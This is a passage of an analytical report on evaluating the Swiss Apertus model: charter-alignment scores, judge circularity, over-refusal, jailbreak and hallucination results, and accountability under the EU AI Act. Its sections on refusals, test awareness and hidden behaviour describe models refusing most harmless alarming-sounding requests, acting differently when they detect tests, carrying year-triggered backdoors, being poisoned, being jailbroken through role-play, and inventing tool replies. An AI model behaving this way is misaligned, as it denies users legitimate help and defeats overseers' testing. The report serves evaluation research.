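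The choice of questions may matter more than the choice of judge. All 8,354 questions came from a collection about safety, which the team chose over several alternatives because it aligned the model best. The model was therefore trained to apply the charter mainly to requests that might cause harm. Probably few of the questions called for building consensus or describing a popular initiative neutrally, the parts of this charter that distinguish it from a company's.

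### The scores at each stage

Xu and colleagues measure charter alignment as a length-controlled win rate. A judge model compares each Apertus answer with a baseline model's answer to the same question and picks the better one, and a statistical correction offsets judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. A score of 66.7% therefore means that, after this correction, the judge preferred Apertus in about two-thirds of comparisons, not that Apertus follows the charter two-thirds of the time.

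The table also includes AlpacaEval, a general test of chat quality scored in the same way, and the share of refusals on a test of harmless questions that look harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Model and stage | Charter alignment | AlpacaEval | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B after fine-tuning | 33.4 | 20.0 | 3.6 |
| 8B after reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 20.6 | 7.6 |
| 8B after preference training | 56.8 | 32.7 | 79.0 |
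| 8B after charter training | 66.7 | 42.7 | 81.5 |
| 70B after fine-tuning | 41.7 | 22.6 | 2.9 |
| 70B after reinforcement learning | 50.9 | 25.9 | 24.7 |
| 70B after preference training | 72.2 | 59.4 | 67.6 |

The 70B model has no row for charter training because the team released it without that stage. In trials, the stage had made the model worse, most visibly at mathematics. After the release, the team traced the problem to tokenizer settings that differed between the preference run and the charter run. With consistent settings, training was stable, but the charter score rose by only 2.4%. Coding improved by 1.1% and chat quality fell by 1.2%.

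This affects what the team can claim about its values. Outsiders can check the claim "We trained the model on a published charter", and for version 1.5 it is true of the smaller model. Neither alignment stage of the released 70B model used the charter, though its fine-tuning data included 88 questions and answers about the charter among several million examples. Xu and colleagues state openly that the larger model did not undergo charter-based alignment, but a ministry that chooses it because of the charter could easily miss this.

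The released 70B model nevertheless has the higher charter score, at 72.2%. Even for the 8B model, preference training without the charter raised the score by 22.5 points, more than twice as much as charter training did. A high score is therefore poor evidence of charter training. Perhaps much of the charter describes qualities of any good answer, such as accuracy and courtesy, and the judge rewards them however the model learned them.

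### Why the models refuse more

The refusal figures come from the hard subset of OR-Bench, a test that Justin Cui and colleagues built to measure over-refusal. They used a language model to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming. The hard subset contains about a thousand of these that even strong models tended to refuse. A pharmacist's question about which common painkillers are dangerous together is the same kind of request.

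Some of the rewritten requests are still harmful, and a model is right to refuse those, so Xu and colleagues present the figures as a trend, not as an absolute rate of over-refusal. Part of the rise is probably an improvement, because after fine-tuning, the 8B model refused only 3.6% of the requests. If harmful requests are at all common in the test, it must have answered many that it should have refused.

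The final figure is still too high for legitimate refusals to explain. Even if half of all requests deserved a refusal, which is a generous assumption, and the 8B model refused every one, its 81.5% refusal rate means it also refused at least 63% of the harmless requests. For the 70B model, the same calculation gives at least 35%. These are serious failures for a chatbot in a hospital or an advice centre, where people have good reasons to ask about overdoses or violence.

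Charter training added just 2.5 points to the 8B model's refusal rate. The team had anticipated overrefusal and instructed the judge that the model "should not learn to overrefuse". Nearly all of the rise came in preference training, where about 11% of the questions came from safety collections. The helpfulness rubric for the online stage doesn't mention harm. The most plausible explanation for the rise is that the Qwen judge, itself trained to refuse, scored refusals highly. The 70B model's refusal rate had already climbed to 24.7% during reinforcement learning, although that stage trained mainly on mathematics, code, puzzles and instruction following. Xu and colleagues don't explain this earlier rise.

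So the largest measured change in how these models treat their users came from training stages that didn't use the charter. Someone who read the charter to learn how Apertus behaves would not expect this change.

### Does the score measure values or agreement with a judge?

Training and testing both use the charter and a judge model, so the result could be circular. If the same judge model were used for both, a rising score could simply mean that Apertus had learned to produce answers that this judge rates highly.

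Xu and colleagues don't say which model judged the charter test, so it has to be inferred. They write that openly released models score the tests that need a judge, and they name Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the judge for AlpacaEval and similar tests. For the table of scores by stage, they switched AlpacaEval and a related test, Arena-Hard, to OpenAI models, but they don't list the charter test among those they switched. The charter judge probably stayed the same, because the trained 70B model's charter score after reinforcement learning is 50.9% both in that table and in a separate set of experiments that used other judges for the chat tests. Llama 3.3 70B is the most likely judge, though a Qwen model, which the team also used for some tests, is possible. The charter test's entry in the list of settings doesn't name the baseline model either. The team has published its test configurations, so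 reading the code could settle both questions, but the judge and the baseline should be named alongside a figure this central.

If the judge is Llama, the result isn't directly circular, because Meta's model scored what Alibaba's model had taught. The two models may still favour similar answers, because companies train on overlapping web text and towards similar ideas of a good answer. Both can score a confident, well-organised reply highly for reasons unrelated to Swiss values.

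A judge's score for a particular virtue may not reflect that virtue. Across 6.2 million answers, the large Qwen judge's ratings for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. This is partly because strong models tend to be better at everything. In a similar collection, the correlations were still between 0.64 and 0.75 after the team removed the effects of the question and the answering model. The ratings seem to largely reflect one overall impression, and a rating for adherence to a charter may do the same.

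The table gives a reason to suspect that charter training mostly taught the 8B model to write answers that judges like. It raised the model's charter score by 9.9 points, but it also raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.0, and AlpacaEval, which GPT-4.1 scored, has nothing to do with the charter. However, the Arena-Hard score barely moved, from 33.6 to 33.8, so the improvement wasn't general. Answer length doesn't explain the charter scores well either. In one early experiment with the older 70B model, preference training shortened the average answer from 280 to 160 tokens and still raised the charter score from 21.9% to 50.8%. The coding score fell from 60.5% to 44.3% in the same run, so a developer who picked models by charter score alone could have released one that was much worse at programming.

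To separate the charter's effect from the judge's taste, the team could repeat the stage with the same questions and judge, but ask for advice on general quality and leave out the charter. Any extra gain from the real version would be due to the charter. A stricter test would change one clause, for instance by replacing the preference for gradual reform with strict silence on the pace of change, and check whether answers on that subject change accordingly. The 8B charter stage is short enough for a university to run several versions. Charter training probably changed the 8B model's answers, but without such a control it is uncertain how much of the change reflects the charter.

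### Better tests

Human raters are the obvious alternative to a judge model, and the Apertus team has experience with them. To compare translations, it showed bilingual people the output of four models side by side, without naming the models, and asked for a rating from 0 to 100. Swiss residents could compare answers to contested questions in the same way. An answer's neutrality depends on whether people on opposite sides find it fair, so the team would need raters with different politics and should publish each group's ratings separately. Human raters cost more and disagree with one another, but on contested questions the test should measure that disagreement too.

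Paired requests can also test neutrality. The tester asks the model for the best case for abolishing the army, then for the best case for keeping it, and compares the effort, length and number of caveats. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of political prompts. Language models graded the responses, but comparing the effort in two essays is easier than judging whether one essay is neutral.

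The questions should also be new. The team consulted the charter test while developing the models, and used test results to adjust the wording of the judge's and teacher's instructions by hand. Such adjustments can raise a score without improving behaviour elsewhere. The team kept six other tests aside to detect this, but those cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages, and none covers values. An outside group could write dilemmas after training has ended and keep them secret until the test. Refusal should be a wrong answer to some of them, because a model that refuses four-fifths of the alarming-sounding requests in OR-Bench could otherwise appear principled just by refusing.

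Long conversations need separate tests. Online preference training limited questions and answers to 2,048 tokens each, and charter training limited the two together to 4,096. The context window is 64 times as long. Neither stage prepared the model for a user who argues with it for an hour, or who pastes in a party manifesto and asks for comments. Most complaints about version 1.0 concerned long conversations, which tended to break down into nonsense, particularly when users switched languages. Thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, is another gap. Both alignment stages ran with it off, and the 19 tests that the team repeated with it on don't include the charter test.

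The team measured charter alignment in one language, but Apertus covers more than 1,000. Manual checks before the release suggest that good behaviour in one language doesn't always carry over to another. When testers asked questions that took harmful health advice for granted, the models consistently warned them in English, German, French and Italian, but not in Serbian. An outside group could learn a good deal without testing every language, by translating the same dilemmas into Romansh, Albanian, Portuguese and a few others that many people in Switzerland speak, and having native speakers rate the answers.

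### Do trained values last?

Organisations that download Apertus will often train it further on their own documents or customer conversations. This can weaken the values that the developer trained in, even if the new data is unrelated to those values.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested this with compassion for animals, because developers rarely train for that value and its effects are therefore easier to isolate. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, in which concern for animals goes with good results, and another on questions with compassionate answers. They then asked both versions 26 new questions about farming, wildlife, research and similar subjects, which they had designed so that a refusal would score poorly. The version trained on about 3,000 documents scored 77%, and the one trained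 on questions and answers scored 40%.

They then trained the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 5,000 examples, the documents' advantage had disappeared. A company adapting a chatbot to its own business could easily use that many examples.

The study is small, and its comparison favours the documents, which contained about 27 times as many tokens as the answers used to train the other version. It is also a clear case of the problem with judge models, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also contradict themselves on their main result. They list gains that survive later fine-tuning among their contributions, but report in the abstract that the advantage vanished. The abstract seems more reliable because it gives the number of examples at which this happened.

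Other recent work fits the more pessimistic reading. Jiaming Ji and colleagues (2025) found that further training quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, and that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. Further training on a narrow task can also replace good behaviour with bad. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave malicious or power-seeking answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

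Values may last longer if developers introduce them earlier. Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained models on extra documents about AI systems that behave well, and found less misbehaviour in tests. Post-training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. A public developer that controls its own pretraining could try this with a charter, whereas AI Singapore, which starts from finished Qwen models, could add such documents only in later training. But values that are hard to remove are also hard to replace, which would be a disadvantage for users abroad who want different clauses.

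The team trains Apertus on its charter at the very end of training, with very small changes to the weights. No later stage of the team's own work can overwrite the charter, but these studies found this kind of late training fragile. The team could measure this fragility by fine-tuning the released 8B model on 5,000 ordinary examples and running the charter test again. If the score falls, organisations that want to keep the charter could repeat the two-hour stage after adapting the model, since the team has published the code and the judge's instructions.

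## Which properties can be measured, and how far can the results be relied on?

A public developer can publish dozens of figures about its model, including a charter score, and some are much better evidence than others. Records can establish which data the developer used or how much electricity the training took. Tests can only estimate how often the model invents facts or helps with a crime, and no current test can establish whether it has hidden behaviour or will act well in unforeseen situations.

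Even records need careful reading. Xu and colleagues estimate that the main training runs of Apertus 1.5 used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours, based on roughly 2 million processor hours at 560 watts. They list the machines and hours for each stage, so a reader can check the calculation. But they assumed the 560 watts rather than measuring it, and the total leaves out post-training, testing and experiments. The whole project had an allocation of 9 million processor hours, or about 5 gigawatt-hours by the same method. Xu and colleagues give both figures, but quoting only the smaller one would understate the project's energy use by a factor of more than four.

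### Turning the AI Act into benchmarks

A test is more useful if it measures something the developer has promised or the law requires. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried to link tests to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. They sorted the Act's obligations under the EU's principles for trustworthy AI, turned these into technical requirements and chose existing benchmarks for each one (*COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024).

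One of their benchmarks for robustness is the BoolQ Contrast Set, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with small edits that can change the right answer. A model that misses details in the passage will therefore make mistakes. For resistance to attack, they use LLM RuLES, which tests whether a user can get the model to break a rule it has been given, such as keeping a password secret.

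*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that none of the 12 models tested on about 27 benchmarks fully complied with the Act. Because the Act sets no pass marks for benchmarks, this result is better read as evidence that every model did badly on at least one of them than as a legal verdict.

The suite has no technical requirement for human agency. That seems right, since whether an official can overrule a chatbot depends on the office that uses it and can't be determined from the model's answers. The researchers also found critical shortcomings in the benchmarks, and they suggest that developers might show better compliance by giving regulators information they now keep secret. A public developer that has already published its data and methods has an advantage where compliance depends on such disclosure.

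### Bias and toxicity

The table gives the main safety results for Apertus and three other models, as percentages reported by Xu and colleagues. Higher is better for BBQ and ToxiGen, and lower is better for toxic continuations and HarmBench. WMDP has no preferred direction.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
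| BBQ | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| ToxiGen | 70.4 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 86.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 | 87.3 |
| Toxic continuations, seven languages | 4.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| HarmBench | 35.2 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 | 21.0 | 1.6 | 39.2 |
| WMDP | 51.4 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 57.1 |

BBQ, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, tests for social stereotypes. A typical item might describe a student and a pensioner who both asked for help in a phone shop, and then ask which of them couldn't use the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds that information, and the model has to name the right person whether or not the answer fits the stereotype. The score is the share of questions answered correctly. Each question has three options, so guessing would give about 33%.

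The larger Apertus 1.5 model has the best BBQ score in the comparison and the smaller one has the second worst. But a low score can come from poor reading comprehension as well as from prejudice. The original test separately measures whether wrong answers tend to match the stereotype, but the Apertus table gives only the share of correct answers. BBQ is also in English and covers stereotypes common in the United States, so a good score is little evidence of how the model treats Kosovans in Switzerland.

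Journalists have also looked at bias in Apertus. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* links to the outlet's own report, headlined "Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts". An open model can still be biased, because publishing the training data lets others look for the cause of a bias but doesn't remove it.

Political bias needs different tests. The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) built a question-answering service that looks up World Bank documents and uses the first generation of Apertus to answer. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested the service with questions that assumed one of 110 false claims, each worded in a left-leaning and a right-leaning way. Apertus corrected the claim in 10.9% of the left-leaning versions and 10.0% of the right-leaning ones. The test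 showed no political lean, but largely because the model corrected so few claims in either version. OpenAI's GPT-5, in the same set-up, corrected 26.4% and 30.0%.

Toxicity scores are easy to misread. ToxiGen is a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minorities that Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues generated with a language model in 2022. In the usual version of the test, the model classifies each statement as hateful or not, and its score is the share of answers that match human labels. The score measures how well a model recognises hate, but a model that scores well can still write hateful text.

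Other tests measure the text a model writes. In one, the model continues the opening of a text from the web, and a second model judges whether the continuation is toxic. In the multilingual version of this test, toxic continuations rose from 4.7% to 7.9% for the smaller Apertus model and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the larger one, while both models' ToxiGen scores improved a lot. Xu and colleagues describe the toxicity as "low throughout", which is fair, but they don't comment on the increase.

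The team consulted BBQ and ToxiGen while developing the alignment stages, but held out the continuation tests and HarmBench. Developers tend to improve what they measure during development, and this may be an example. The evidence is mixed, because results on HarmBench also improved.

### Resistance to misuse

HarmBench, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2024), sends the model requests for things like malware, defamation or help with a crime. A classifier then labels whether each answer does what was asked, and the attack success rate is the share of answers that do.

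The smaller Apertus 1.5 model complied with 1.3% of direct requests. It complied with 31.5% when testers disguised the requests using human-written tricks for getting around refusals, such as asking the model to play a character without rules. The combined figure in the table, 26.5%, implies about five disguised requests for every direct one. With equal numbers of each, it would have been 16.4%. The separate figures are more useful because a town hall, which mostly has to worry about careless or curious users, would look at the direct requests, while someone studying organised abuse would look at the disguised ones.

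A model that refused every request would score zero, so these results have to be read alongside the over-refusal figures in the previous section. Even so, Apertus is far behind Qwen3.5 9B, which has a rate of 1.6% on the same mix of requests. Apertus is also fairly easy to attack through images. On MM-SafetyBench, which puts the harmful part of a request into an image, 38.0% of attacks succeeded against the smaller model and 28.5% against the larger one. Three of the four comparison models did better than both Apertus models.

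Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited ability, rather than its alignment. WMDP, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024, roughly measures that ability with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are a proxy for knowledge that would help an attacker. Each has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Apertus 1.5 scores 53.5% and 56.7%, about two points more than its predecessors.

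It isn't obvious how much of this knowledge a developer should want a model to have. Much of it is ordinary science, and a model that learned less of it would also be worse at helping a biology student. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't show that the model could guide someone through laboratory work. In general, developers must also assess an open-weight model as if a user had removed its refusals.

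### What counts as a hallucination?

A model hallucinates when it states something false or unfounded as fact. HalluLens (Bang et al., 2025) measures this with several tests, and Apertus 1.5's scores varied widely across them.

One test asks short factual questions about real subjects on Wikipedia. A judge model sorts the replies into correct answers, hallucinations and refusals. The smaller model hallucinated on 71.5% of the questions, almost the same as its predecessor (71.9%), and answered only 15.2% correctly. Excluding refusals, about 82% of its answers were wrong. The larger model's hallucination rate rose from 54.0% to 59.6%.

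In another test, models get questions about things that don't exist, and the right response is to say so or decline to answer. The smaller model's abstention rate rose from 27.0% to 87.1% when the names were completely invented, but only from 18.5% to 38.2% when they combined parts of real names, as the name of an imaginary medicine might.

The model now makes up descriptions of invented things less than a fifth as often as before, but it still gets most factual questions wrong and hasn't improved on them. A developer's promise that its model "hallucinates less" therefore can't be checked until the developer says which kind of error it means.

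Businesses and public offices often also care whether their chatbots, which look up documents to answer questions, stick to what those documents say. The Zurich digital agency Liip calls this faithfulness and measures it in ZüriCityGPT, a service that answers questions using the city's website. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Swissinfo that faithfulness is the agency's most important criterion, and that Liip has not yet used Apertus in client projects.

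Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) gives average scores from real use, on a scale where 1 is best:

| Model | Answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 1,466 | 0.53 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 287 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,935 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 216 | 0.84 |

The gap is large, but the two services differ in more than their models. The OpenAI version receives up to 32,000 tokens of source text with each question and the Apertus version only 16,000, and they use different software to find that text. Refusals also lower the score because they don't rest on any source, and Liip doesn't make clear which of its published figures still include them.

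Liip's automatic scoring can give odd results. When asked who the mayor of Zurich was, Apertus 1.5 correctly replied that the documents it had received didn't name the mayor, and it scored 2 points out of 6. Apertus 1.0 had given a name that Liip describes as outdated, and it scored 3.

The UNICC study suggests a similar weakness, and its comparison is more even because Apertus and GPT-5 used the same search system. On questions about a single document, Apertus was correct 69.0% of the time and GPT-5 84.7%. On questions that mostly combined several documents, the figures were 58.5% and 85.7%. In one answer about World Bank funding, Apertus assigned the Comoros' grant to Madagascar and Mozambique's grant to the Comoros. Dandapani and colleagues also measured how closely the wording resembled a reference answer, and the two models scored within 1.4 points of each other, so an office that checked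 its chatbot with a similarity score would have missed the problem.

The paper calls its evaluation independent, although three of its six authors work at EPFL, including Martin Jaggi, who co-leads Apertus. This connection matters less than it might because most of the results are unfavorable to Apertus.

### How much of a score is chance?

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 prompts and it fails on 10. The failure rate is 5%, but another 200 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

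[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.05 and n = 200, the interval is (0.0596 ± 0.0317) / 1.0192, or about 2.7% to 9.0%. The tester can't tell from this result whether the model fails once in 37 prompts or once in 11. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many prompts.

A test with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. The UNICC service complied with none of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, but the interval for its failure rate still extends up to 3.7%. At 10,000 such requests a year, that would mean as many as 370 failures.

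Small tests give the least precise results. Liip put the same 20 questions to the old and new versions of Apertus and found that the share of acceptable answers fell from 100% to 85%, a difference of three answers. The 95% confidence interval for the new version alone runs from 64% to 95%. WMDP has thousands of questions, but each score is still uncertain by about 1.6 points either way, so a two-point rise is near the limit of what the test can detect. The Apertus safety table has no intervals, though adding them would have taken the team very little work.

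A confidence interval covers only the chance variation in which prompts the tester drew. It is reliable only if the prompts fairly represent what the tester wants to know about and the judge grades the responses correctly. Benchmark prompts are not a sample of what residents ask a city chatbot.

### When the judge changes

In the UNICC study, the measured attack success rate depended heavily on which model judged the answers. Dandapani and colleagues sent 320 HarmBench requests to the service and had two judge models score the same answers. HarmBench's official classifier gave a rate of 2.19% (interval 1.07% to 4.45%), while Llama 3.3 70B gave 12.81% (interval 9.49% to 17.06%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the judges is larger than chance would explain.

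The lower figure, 2.19%, is also unreliable because it counts unscored answers as safe. The official classifier failed on 47.5% of the Apertus answers because they were too long for it, yet the figure is the seven answers it flagged divided by all 320. Among the roughly 168 answers it did score, which were the shorter ones, the rate is about 4.2%.

Dandapani and colleagues also compare their 2.19% with a published rate of 31.9% for Apertus without the service around it, and describe the difference as an order-of-magnitude drop. They call the 31.9% a rate for direct requests, but it matches the combined figure for the first 70B model in the table above, which includes disguised requests. The UNICC test used no disguised requests, so although the service's safeguards may well help, this comparison can't show by how much.

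The Apertus team handled a similar change better. It judged HalluLens with a Qwen model instead of the much larger Llama model the test's designers used, and it warns that its scores can't be compared with the official ranking. When it repeated the scoring with a third model as judge, the rates changed by at most two points, so the 5.6-point increase in hallucinations for the larger Apertus model looks real.

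### Leaked and recognised tests

Most of these tests have been on the public web for years, so their questions can end up in training data. A model that has seen BBQ with its answers could score well without being less biased. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found that some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new ones.

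The Apertus team removes test questions from its fine-tuning data, and outsiders can search the released pretraining data for them. Searching finds copies more easily than paraphrases or translations, which is another reason for testers to use new, secret questions.

A more recent worry is that models can distinguish tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to rate how likely each was to be a test. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Many test prompts are easy to spot because few real users ask for instructions for making a bomb in a single, neatly worded sentence.

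Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were aware of being tested than when they were not. A good test result could therefore partly reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested.

These were powerful commercial models, and Apertus is much weaker. However, Jord Nguyen and colleagues (2025) could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, which is as large as the bigger Apertus model. This shows that Llama represents the difference, but not that it acts on it. A laboratory could run the same check on Apertus and then suppress the signal to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

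### Outside checks before release

Three organisations tested Apertus 1.5 for dangerous abilities before its release. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, examined its use for hacking. The defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed its overall risk, and Spiez Laboratory, which belongs to the same ministry, looked at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Xu and colleagues report that Orange Cyberdefense found the model of limited use to attackers, and much less useful than other common open-weight models, partly because it couldn't keep to the strict output formats that automated attacks require. The team's own testers got realistic-looking weapons recipes from versions of the model without refusals, but judged that none contained enough information to build anything and that all the information was already on the web.

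These results are reassuring, but they come only from the developers' summary. Two of the three outside testers also belong to the state that pays for much of the model. This may be unavoidable in a small country, where hardly anyone else has the expertise to judge a nerve-agent recipe. The developers could at least publish the testers' conclusions in the testers' own words.

Some of the internal tests set a low bar. For propaganda, the testers tried and failed to produce social media posts and short articles in several smaller languages that free online detectors would not recognise as machine-written. But people don't run the social media posts they read through a detector, so a post can mislead them even if a detector would catch it.

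The team is more candid about what it didn't test. It reports no results from its manual tests on suicide and self-harm because it could not be sure that they measured what they were supposed to. A benchmark on emotional attachment to chatbots was not ready in time. These are serious gaps for a model that schools and town halls may offer to the public, and a ministry would want to fill them before using it.

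Another 15 organisations checked whether the models worked properly in practice. One of them, OnPrem.ai, noticed that the larger model sometimes requested information from another program and then made up the reply instead of waiting for it. Internal testing had missed the problem, which was caused by a faulty configuration file that the team then corrected.

### What no test settles

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model can have a hidden behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong, and testers generally don't know what the trigger might be.

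Outsiders could plant a hidden trigger in a public model by poisoning its training data. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to subtler behaviour. Anyone can search Apertus's training data for such documents, but they would have to know what to look for among trillions of tokens.

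Complete records of the data may not be enough either. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company made it, particularly in smaller languages, which version 1.0 did not do. The team found nothing in the post-training data that names another developer as the model's maker. Xu and colleagues suspect that text generated by other models is the cause, and they cite research in which a model adopted its teacher model's identity from training examples even after the researchers had removed every mention of that identity. If this is the explanation, a developer could publish every document it used and still not know what the model had learned from them.

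A more ordinary problem is that people use models in ways their developers did not foresee. UNICC wanted its service to decline questions that the World Bank documents don't cover, but Apertus declined only 35.0% of plainly unrelated trivia questions, compared with 86.5% for GPT-5. When asked about the main character in a British sitcom, Apertus answered that the documents did not mention him, then gave his name as "definitely" Martin Plimpington, although the correct name is Victor Meldrew. UNICC found this because it wrote a test for its own service, and a hospital or a tax office would have to write different tests.

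Developers can turn each unexpected problem into a test for later models. For example, the team added an automatic measure of repetition to its tests in response to the complaints about long conversations with Apertus 1.0. The team found the confusion about identity in version 1.5 by hand, because none of its benchmarks covered it.

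## Who answers for the model after it is released?

Someone who finds a fault in Apertus after its release first has to work out who can fix it. The developer trained the model, a host runs it on its own computers, another organisation may have built a service on it, and a public funder paid for the training. The canton of Ticino's translation tool is an example of how these parties divide the work.

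In EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the canton of Ticino explains that its staff may use online services such as DeepL but sometimes have to anonymise documents by hand first. Artificialy, a local company, therefore fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model for translation, and the canton's computer centre runs the model on its own processors. About 100 employees were due to test the tool first. Swissinfo reports that the migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages.

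| Role | Ticino's translation tool | A service on Swisscom's platform | What this party controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS | The same | Training data, original weights, new versions |
| Host | The canton's computer centre | Swisscom | Access, security, which version runs |
| Service builder | Artificialy | Swisscom's business customer | Fine-tuning, instructions, filters |
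| Funder of the model | ETH Board and CSCS | The same | Whether anyone maintains the model |

If the tool mistranslates a letter about a residence permit, the resident should be able to hold the canton responsible, since the canton chose the tool and sent the letter. The canton can then turn to Artificialy. Neither has much of a claim on the developer. The use policy for version 1.0 required users to indemnify EPFL and ETH Zurich, and described each user as an "independent controller" of personal data, meaning the party responsible under privacy law for how the data is used.

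This is mostly fair, because Artificialy changed the weights and the developer's safety tests don't cover the tool. Artificialy's own tests, in which fine-tuning raised the translation score from 90% to 94%, are more relevant, though the company has an interest in good results because it sells the product. But EU rules wouldn't treat Artificialy as the developer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the first 8B model, that would mean training on about 5 trillion tokens.

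The canton still depends on the developer for anything to do with the training data. Rudi Belotti of the canton's computer centre told EPFL that the data was "not proprietary or copyright-protected but released for AI training". That is wrong for most of the web pages, whose authors hold the copyright and had simply not opted out. EPFL published the statement without a correction. A canton that picks a model for ethical reasons needs accurate information about the facts behind those reasons, and here only the developer could have supplied it.

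Swisscom was among the first to deploy Apertus, on what it calls its Sovereign Swiss AI Platform, according to CyberInsider's *Switzerland launches Apertus, a public open source AI model built for privacy*. A central host can reach every customer with one update, whereas Artificialy would have to repeat its fine-tuning to use corrected weights. But a customer who gets poor answers may not know whether the model or the hosting is the cause. Xu and colleagues compared the 70B model at five providers and on their own servers, and found average response times ranging from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. They could not compare the quality of the answers, partly because several providers don't offer the kind of access most of the benchmarks need.

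### When does a model pose systemic risk?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold, and the European Commission can decide that a model below it does because of the model's abilities or reach.

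A simple rule gives the approximate number of operations, C, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For the larger Apertus models this gives:

- version 1.0: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴
- version 1.5: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴

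The second figure includes the first because the Act counts cumulative compute, and the team made version 1.5 by training the old weights on another 2 trillion tokens. The total is about 71% of the threshold.

The rule leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The speeds that Xu and colleagues logged imply about 4.6 × 10¹¹ operations per token in the main stages of version 1.5, compared with 4.2 × 10¹¹ under the rule. In the last step of the context extension, the figure was about 1.4 × 10¹². At these rates, the continued pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 0.84 × 10²⁴ under the rule. Even if the estimate for version 1.0 is also 9% too low, the total before post-training is about 8 × 10²⁴, which is still below the threshold.

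Apertus 2.0, which Swissinfo reports is planned for 2027, could cross the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches it at about 24 trillion training tokens, and one with 100 billion at about 17 trillion. The EUROPA consortium's model, with over 400 billion parameters, would need only about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than half of what OpenEuroLLM used for Prelude. That assumes the model uses all its parameters for every token, which many large models don't.

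Compute is a crude measure of danger. Training Apertus took most of the compute needed to trigger the presumption, yet outside testers found the model less useful to attackers than other common open-weight models. Bommasani and colleagues call compute thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to make them easy to revise or replace.

Above the threshold, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It then has to:

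- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

It would also lose the exemption for open-source models. The duty to protect the weights makes sense before release but has little point once anyone can download them.

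### What the Commission can enforce

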